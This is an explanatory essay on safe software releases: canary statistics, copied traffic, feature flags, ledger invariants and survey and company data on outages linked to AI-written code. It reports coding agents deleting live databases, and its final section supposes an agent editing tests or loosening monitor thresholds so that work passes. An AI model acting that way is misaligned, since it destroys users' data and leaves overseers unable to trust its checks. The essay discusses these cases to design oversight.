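A shop that handles 1,000 refunds a month would need nearly four years to notice that refund failures had doubled from 0.1% to 0.2%, even if half of its customers used the new version and half used the old one. A business of that size can use a canary release to catch a badly broken refund page, but it has to rely on tests to catch smaller faults.

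Rare faults are a problem even for large sites. If a fault strikes once in 100,000 requests, the chance that it appears at least once in a group of 23,500 is

$$1 - (1 - 0.00001)^{23{,}500} \approx 0.21$$

Engineers would need about 300,000 requests, or three and a half days at one request a second, for a 95% chance of seeing the failure. One extra failure also would not stand out among the 24 or so that the old rate of 0.1% would produce anyway. The engineers would notice it only if they sorted failures by type and looked for new types.

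In *You're already running canary servers*, Keleher finds many measures too noisy for automatic decisions and prefers a concrete rule, such as 50,000 successful requests without a single server error. Such a run would show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 0.006%, by the calculation used earlier for hidden scenarios. The rule suits a service that almost never fails, but the shop's checkout would not pass, because its usual error rate of 0.1% would produce about 50 errors in 50,000 requests.

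The formula also assumes that the engineers look at one measure, once. If they check five times and stop at the first significant result, the chance of a false alarm rises from 5% to about 14%. If they test twelve independent measures at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95<sup>12</sup>, or 46%. Engineers can use sequential tests, which allow for repeated looks, and set a stricter significance level for each measure. Both make real faults harder to detect, so the canary needs more traffic.

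### Copied traffic

A team can also try a new version on real requests without showing customers its answers. The system sends a copy of each request to the new version, and a program compares its answer with the one the old version gave the customer. Google calls this traffic teeing.

Copied traffic would expose the error in the agent's simplified checkout code as soon as a real customer had 55 dollars of goods and a 10-dollar discount. The old version would return 50 dollars and the new one 45. One such difference is enough to start an investigation, so the team doesn't need to gather 23,500 requests first. The team can also copy all the traffic instead of 1%. At 100 requests a second, the new version would receive 300,000 requests in 50 minutes, and its errors wouldn't affect customers.

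Testing a new version on copied requests is easy when the requests only look up information, such as the price of a basket. Refunds are harder, because a new version that actually processed the copied request would pay the customer twice. The new version therefore needs its own database and simulated payment services. It also needs to receive every earlier request, since it can't process the return of an order it never recorded. Artificial traffic carries similar risks. Google warns that a load test on a billing system might charge real credit cards.

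Even a shared cache, which stores recent answers for reuse, can distort the comparison. If the old version has just stored an answer, the new version can fetch it without doing the work and will look faster than it is.

### Feature flags and rollback

A feature flag lets a team install new code before any customer uses it. In the shop, it might look like this:

```python
def bill_for(customer, basket, discount):
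    if flags.enabled("new_checkout", customer.id):
        return new_amount_due(basket, discount)
    return amount_due(basket, discount)
```

The engineers can turn the flag on for 1% of customers. Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?* describes running a canary this way. Each customer's ID determines which version they get, so they stay on that version. Otherwise someone might see a total from the new checkout and then pay through the old one, which calculates a different amount. If the bills are wrong, the engineers set the flag to 0%, and everyone returns to the old code without a new release.

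Google Cloud had a worldwide outage on 12 June 2025, partly because a code change had neither a feature flag nor proper error handling, according to the company's incident report (quoted in Willison, 2025). That day somebody added a policy with blank fields, and the system copied it to every region within seconds. The code couldn't handle the blanks, so servers in every region crashed repeatedly. A canary release of the code alone could have passed for weeks, because the code failed only when that data arrived. Teams therefore need to release settings and data gradually too. Google finds that most of its incidents begin with a new version of a program or a change to its configuration.

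Paddo points out that engineers have to add a flag before they need it, because adding one during an outage requires the release they are trying to avoid. Flags also multiply the versions of a program. Ten on-off flags allow 1,024 combinations, and a test suite usually runs only a few of them.

Some changes can't be rolled back. If a new version deletes a database column that the old code needs, restoring the old code won't work. It is safer to add the replacement column first, keep both for a while and delete the old one much later. A team also can't recall an email or a payment, or withdraw an app that customers have already installed on their phones.

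### Rules that a program checks while it runs

The shop can also build rules into the program itself. A runtime invariant is a condition that must always hold and that the program checks while it runs. Bookkeeping has supplied a good one for centuries. A ledger records every transaction as debits and credits, and the two totals must be equal. When a customer pays 50 dollars for 45 dollars of goods and a 5-dollar delivery, the entries are:

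| Account | Debit | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | 50 | |
| Sales | | 45 |
| Delivery income | | 5 |
| **Total** | **50** | **50** |

The program can check this before it saves anything:

```python
def record(entries):
    debits = sum(e.amount for e in entries if e.side == "debit")
    credits = sum(e.amount for e in entries if e.side == "credit")
    if debits != credits:
        raise UnbalancedEntry(debits, credits)
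    ledger.save(entries)
```

Suppose the agent's checkout code fails to add the delivery fee when a discount takes an order below the free-delivery threshold. It charges the customer 45 dollars, but the accounting code separately calculates that the shop is owed 45 for the goods and 5 for delivery. Because the debits total 45 and the credits total 50, the program refuses to save the sale. The check catches this bug without anyone having to anticipate the discount case.

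The check works here because the two sides come from separate calculations. If the accounting code instead calculated delivery income by subtracting the price of the goods from the customer's bill, it would record 0 for delivery. The ledger would balance at 45 dollars, and the shop would keep undercharging.

The function raises its own error instead of using `assert` because Python ignores `assert` statements when a program runs with the optimisation option, much as Rust left Bun's `debug_assert!` out of release builds. A proof can establish an invariant before release, but a runtime check finds a violation only when it happens, so somebody has to decide what the program should do then.

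| Response | What happens to the unbalanced sale | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| Log | The program saves the sale and notes the problem | The rule is new and may itself be wrong |
| Alert | The program saves the sale and calls an engineer | A person can correct the record in time |
| Refuse | The program rejects this sale and accepts others | A wrong record would cost more than a lost sale |
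| Stop | The program accepts no more sales | The whole ledger may be corrupt |

A log helps only if somebody reads it. Singer's *AI Changed How Spotify Builds* describes media files that Spotify's system couldn't process. These failures could go unnoticed for hours because they triggered no alert.

Stopping can do more damage than the original fault. In November 2025, by paddo's account, a database change at the internet company Cloudflare produced a bot-detection file too large for its software. The software crashed instead of handling the error, and the outage lasted nearly six hours. Refusing the new file and continuing with the last good one would probably have been much less disruptive. For the shop's ledger, the engineers might log violations for a week to make sure that the rule doesn't reject legitimate sales, and then have the program refuse violations.

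People have to think of such rules, and they will miss some. Daikon, a system that Michael Ernst and colleagues began developing in the 1990s, infers rules from a program's observed behaviour. It records the values of variables while the program runs and checks them against a list of simple patterns, for example that a number is never negative or that one variable always equals another. It reports the patterns that held every time and were probably not coincidences.

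This method can record a bug as normal. The shop's first refund function pays back the price of the whole order even when the customer returns only one of two shirts. Every refund within 30 days therefore equals what the customer paid for all the goods, and a tool like Daikon could report that as an invariant. A monitor based on it would accept every excessive refund and raise an alarm when somebody corrected the code to refund 15 dollars for one shirt. The owner's rule, that refunds on an order never exceed the payment for its goods, would stop a second refund on the same order. Inferred rules are still useful as a list for the owner to read, since "every refund covers the whole order" looks wrong to anyone who knows the shop.

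### What these checks miss

A canary release exposes some customers to faults first, and they take part in the test without knowing it. If a site receives 100 requests a second and sends 5% of them to a canary that fails on one request in five, 3,600 requests fail in an hour, compared with 72,000 after a full release.

Wrong answers that cause no error can pass every stage. Suppose an agent changes `>= 50` to `> 50` in the delivery rule, so that customers pay 5 dollars for delivery on orders of exactly 50 dollars. If one order in 200 has that total, the average bill rises by 2.5 cents, which no canary on this shop's traffic would detect. The ledger still balances, because the shop does charge for delivery.

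Anthropic had a similar problem when Claude Code began producing worse code. As paddo recounts, the company traced weeks of complaints in 2026 to three changes, including a bug that discarded the model's earlier thinking and an instruction to be brief. Anthropic had tested the brevity instruction internally for weeks and found no regressions in the evaluations it ran. In its April report, it promised broader evaluations, longer trial periods and gradual releases for such changes. A canary release lasting a few hours would have helped little, since the main evidence was users' complaints.

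Small regressions can also accumulate across releases, much as they do in a test suite. Singer reports that individual releases of Spotify's app looked healthy while smaller regressions built up. Suppose each release makes an app 0.5% slower, too little to notice when compared with the previous version. After 50 releases, the app is 28% slower. A team can catch this by checking each version against a fixed limit, such as two seconds to open the app, as well as against the previous version.

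### What production data show about agent-written code

The best-known figures come from DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery. It measures stability by the change failure rate, which is the share of releases that fail, and the rework rate, which is the share of releases that are unplanned responses to a problem in production (RedMonk, 2025). In DORA's 2024 survey of 3,000 people, a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with a 7.2% decrease in stability, according to TechTarget. The 2025 survey of nearly 5,000 people measured the effect differently but still found that greater AI adoption was associated with lower stability (Google Cloud, 2025).

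These surveys provide little evidence about coding agents. Riggins notes in Coelho's interview that 61% of developers in the 2025 survey had never interacted with an AI agent, so their answers mostly concern tools that suggest code to a person. A 2026 DORA survey might have filled this gap, but *DORA Is Pausing the Survey* (Circei, 2026) reports that DORA did not run one.

DORA's 2026 report on the financial return from AI includes a model in which the change failure rate rises from 5% to 6% after a company adopts AI, according to *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (7ynk3r, 2026). If the company also doubled its releases from 100 to 200 a month, failures would rise from 5 to 12 a month. The 6% is a modelled figure, not a measurement of agents' code.

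Records from companies are more recent but disagree. Faros' *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* gives 2026 figures from the company's own data, in which incidents per pull request rose by 242.7% with AI, to more than three times the earlier rate. Faros sells tools for measuring engineering work. Honeycomb's *30 to 70 PRs a Day* describes a single company where AI had a part in at least 82.6% of new lines in June 2026:

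| Period | Incidents per quarter | Compared with 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 average | 18.5 | 1.0 |
| January–March 2026 | 32 | 1.7 |
| April–June 2026 | 53 | 2.9 |

While Honeycomb was merging about 2.5 times as many pull requests as before, incidents per pull request were about 30% below the old rate in the first quarter and about 15% above it in the second. The company concludes that incidents grew roughly in line with the number of changes and that none was spectacular. Honeycomb sells monitoring software and already had feature flags, limited access rights and careful monitoring before it started using agents, so companies without these safeguards may do worse.

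The most favourable figures come from the customer-service software company Intercom. According to Honeycomb, Intercom found that developers later reversed 0.53% of AI-written changes to server code, compared with 5.39% of human-written ones. For browser code, the rates were 0.22% and 2.00%. Honeycomb warns that people may increasingly be left with the harder changes, which would raise their reversal rate even if they worked just as well as before. Intercom's downtime from faulty code also fell by 35% while it doubled its releases, and that comparison doesn't depend on how it divided the work between people and AI.

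Managers' impressions are more negative. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) covers a report in which four in five organisations said that AI code had caused outages. In a June survey by the monitoring company New Relic, cited by paddo, 78% of 200 engineering leaders reported more incidents traceable to AI-generated code, although 94% rated such code better than human-written code at review. Neither result gives a failure rate, and a company that writes most of its code with AI will have some AI-related outages even if agents make fewer mistakes than people.

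Together, these figures support the claim that more changes bring more incidents. They don't show whether an agent's change is riskier than a person's change of the same difficulty, because nobody randomly assigned the work to agents or people.

### Outages that people have blamed on AI

A few published accounts do name an agent's action as the cause. *AI code quality* (Hall, 2026) describes a 2025 case in which Replit, which helps people build software with AI, acknowledged that its agent had deleted data from a user's application database. The company restored the data, then separated development databases from live ones by default. Fortune (2026) reports that the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to update a website when a setup mistake on a new laptop led the automation to misidentify which systems were real. It erased the live site and years of course data. AWS helped him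 recover the data.

Amazon's own cases are less clear. According to a Financial Times report summarised by The Decoder, engineers let the company's Kiro coding tool make changes in December 2025, and it deleted and recreated an environment, interrupting a cost-management service for 13 hours. Amazon blames misconfigured access rights and disputes that AI was the cause. The company says AI played a smaller part in a separate incident in its retail business. In that incident, Hall reports, an engineer followed advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal document.

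A fault in automation caused the much larger AWS disruption of October 2025. Two copies of a program were updating the internet address records for DynamoDB, a database service. One copy stalled, then resumed and applied an old plan after the other had applied a newer one. When the second copy then cleaned up old plans, it deleted the record that was in use. AWS's published explanation doesn't attribute the fault to AI-written code.

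The US outages of November 2026 also do not show that agents' code is unreliable. Microsoft said AI agents had no part in its failure. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that banks and the National Security Agency linked outages to hurried repairs of security flaws that AI had found. *A failure of implementation* (Forlini, 2026) also attributes some failures to the patches. AI had increased the number of urgent changes, which is a different problem from writing faulty code.

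In the Replit and Grigorev cases, the agent could destroy live data while it was supposed to be developing software. Keeping live passwords away from development agents would have prevented this, but better tests of the code would not have.

### Who sets the thresholds

An agent that can edit tests to make them pass can often edit monitors too. If it is asked to deal with an alert that keeps waking engineers, it could find the fault or raise the alert's threshold from 0.2% failed requests to 2%. It could also rename a metric while tidying up, leaving the canary analysis with no data for it. Teams should turn on Spinnaker's option to treat missing data as a failure for the metrics they depend on most.

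The shop can keep its thresholds, rollback rules and invariants in a folder with named owners, as it does its acceptance tests. The shop's owner should approve rules about money, such as the limit on refunds. The engineers who answer alerts should set the limits for errors and speed, because they know which alarms are useful and have to deal with the consequences. An engineer under pressure to launch a feature has a reason to loosen a limit. Google reduces this conflict by employing launch coordination engineers, who belong to its reliability group and, according to Google's *Reliable Product Launches at Scale*, have incentives to put reliability first.

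Rolling back a release should require less permission than continuing it. An agent or an automatic rule can safely start most rollbacks, but only a named person should be able to continue a release after a failed check. The team should write down what counts as failure before the release begins. Database changes are an exception, because undoing one may destroy newer data. Spotify now schedules automated changes during the working hours of the team that owns the software, so that someone who knows the software is available if the rollback doesn't work.

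Teams can leave some monitoring work to ordinary software. CloudKitchens' *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding* describes a system that gives every service standard alerts, for example on slow responses and failed database queries, and adds more when the service gains a new function, so neither people nor agents have to remember to write them. Agents can help investigate once an alert goes off, but Honeycomb's engineers found that AI sometimes identified the cause quickly and sometimes misled them with a confident wrong answer.

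Easy recovery may also make teams less careful. DORA found that good internal platforms were associated with better performance but also more instability, and suggests that teams take more risks when recovery is fast and easy. Those risks may be reasonable when changing a button's colour. For refunds, the shop should count how many customers received the wrong amount before each rollback, as well as how long the rollback took.
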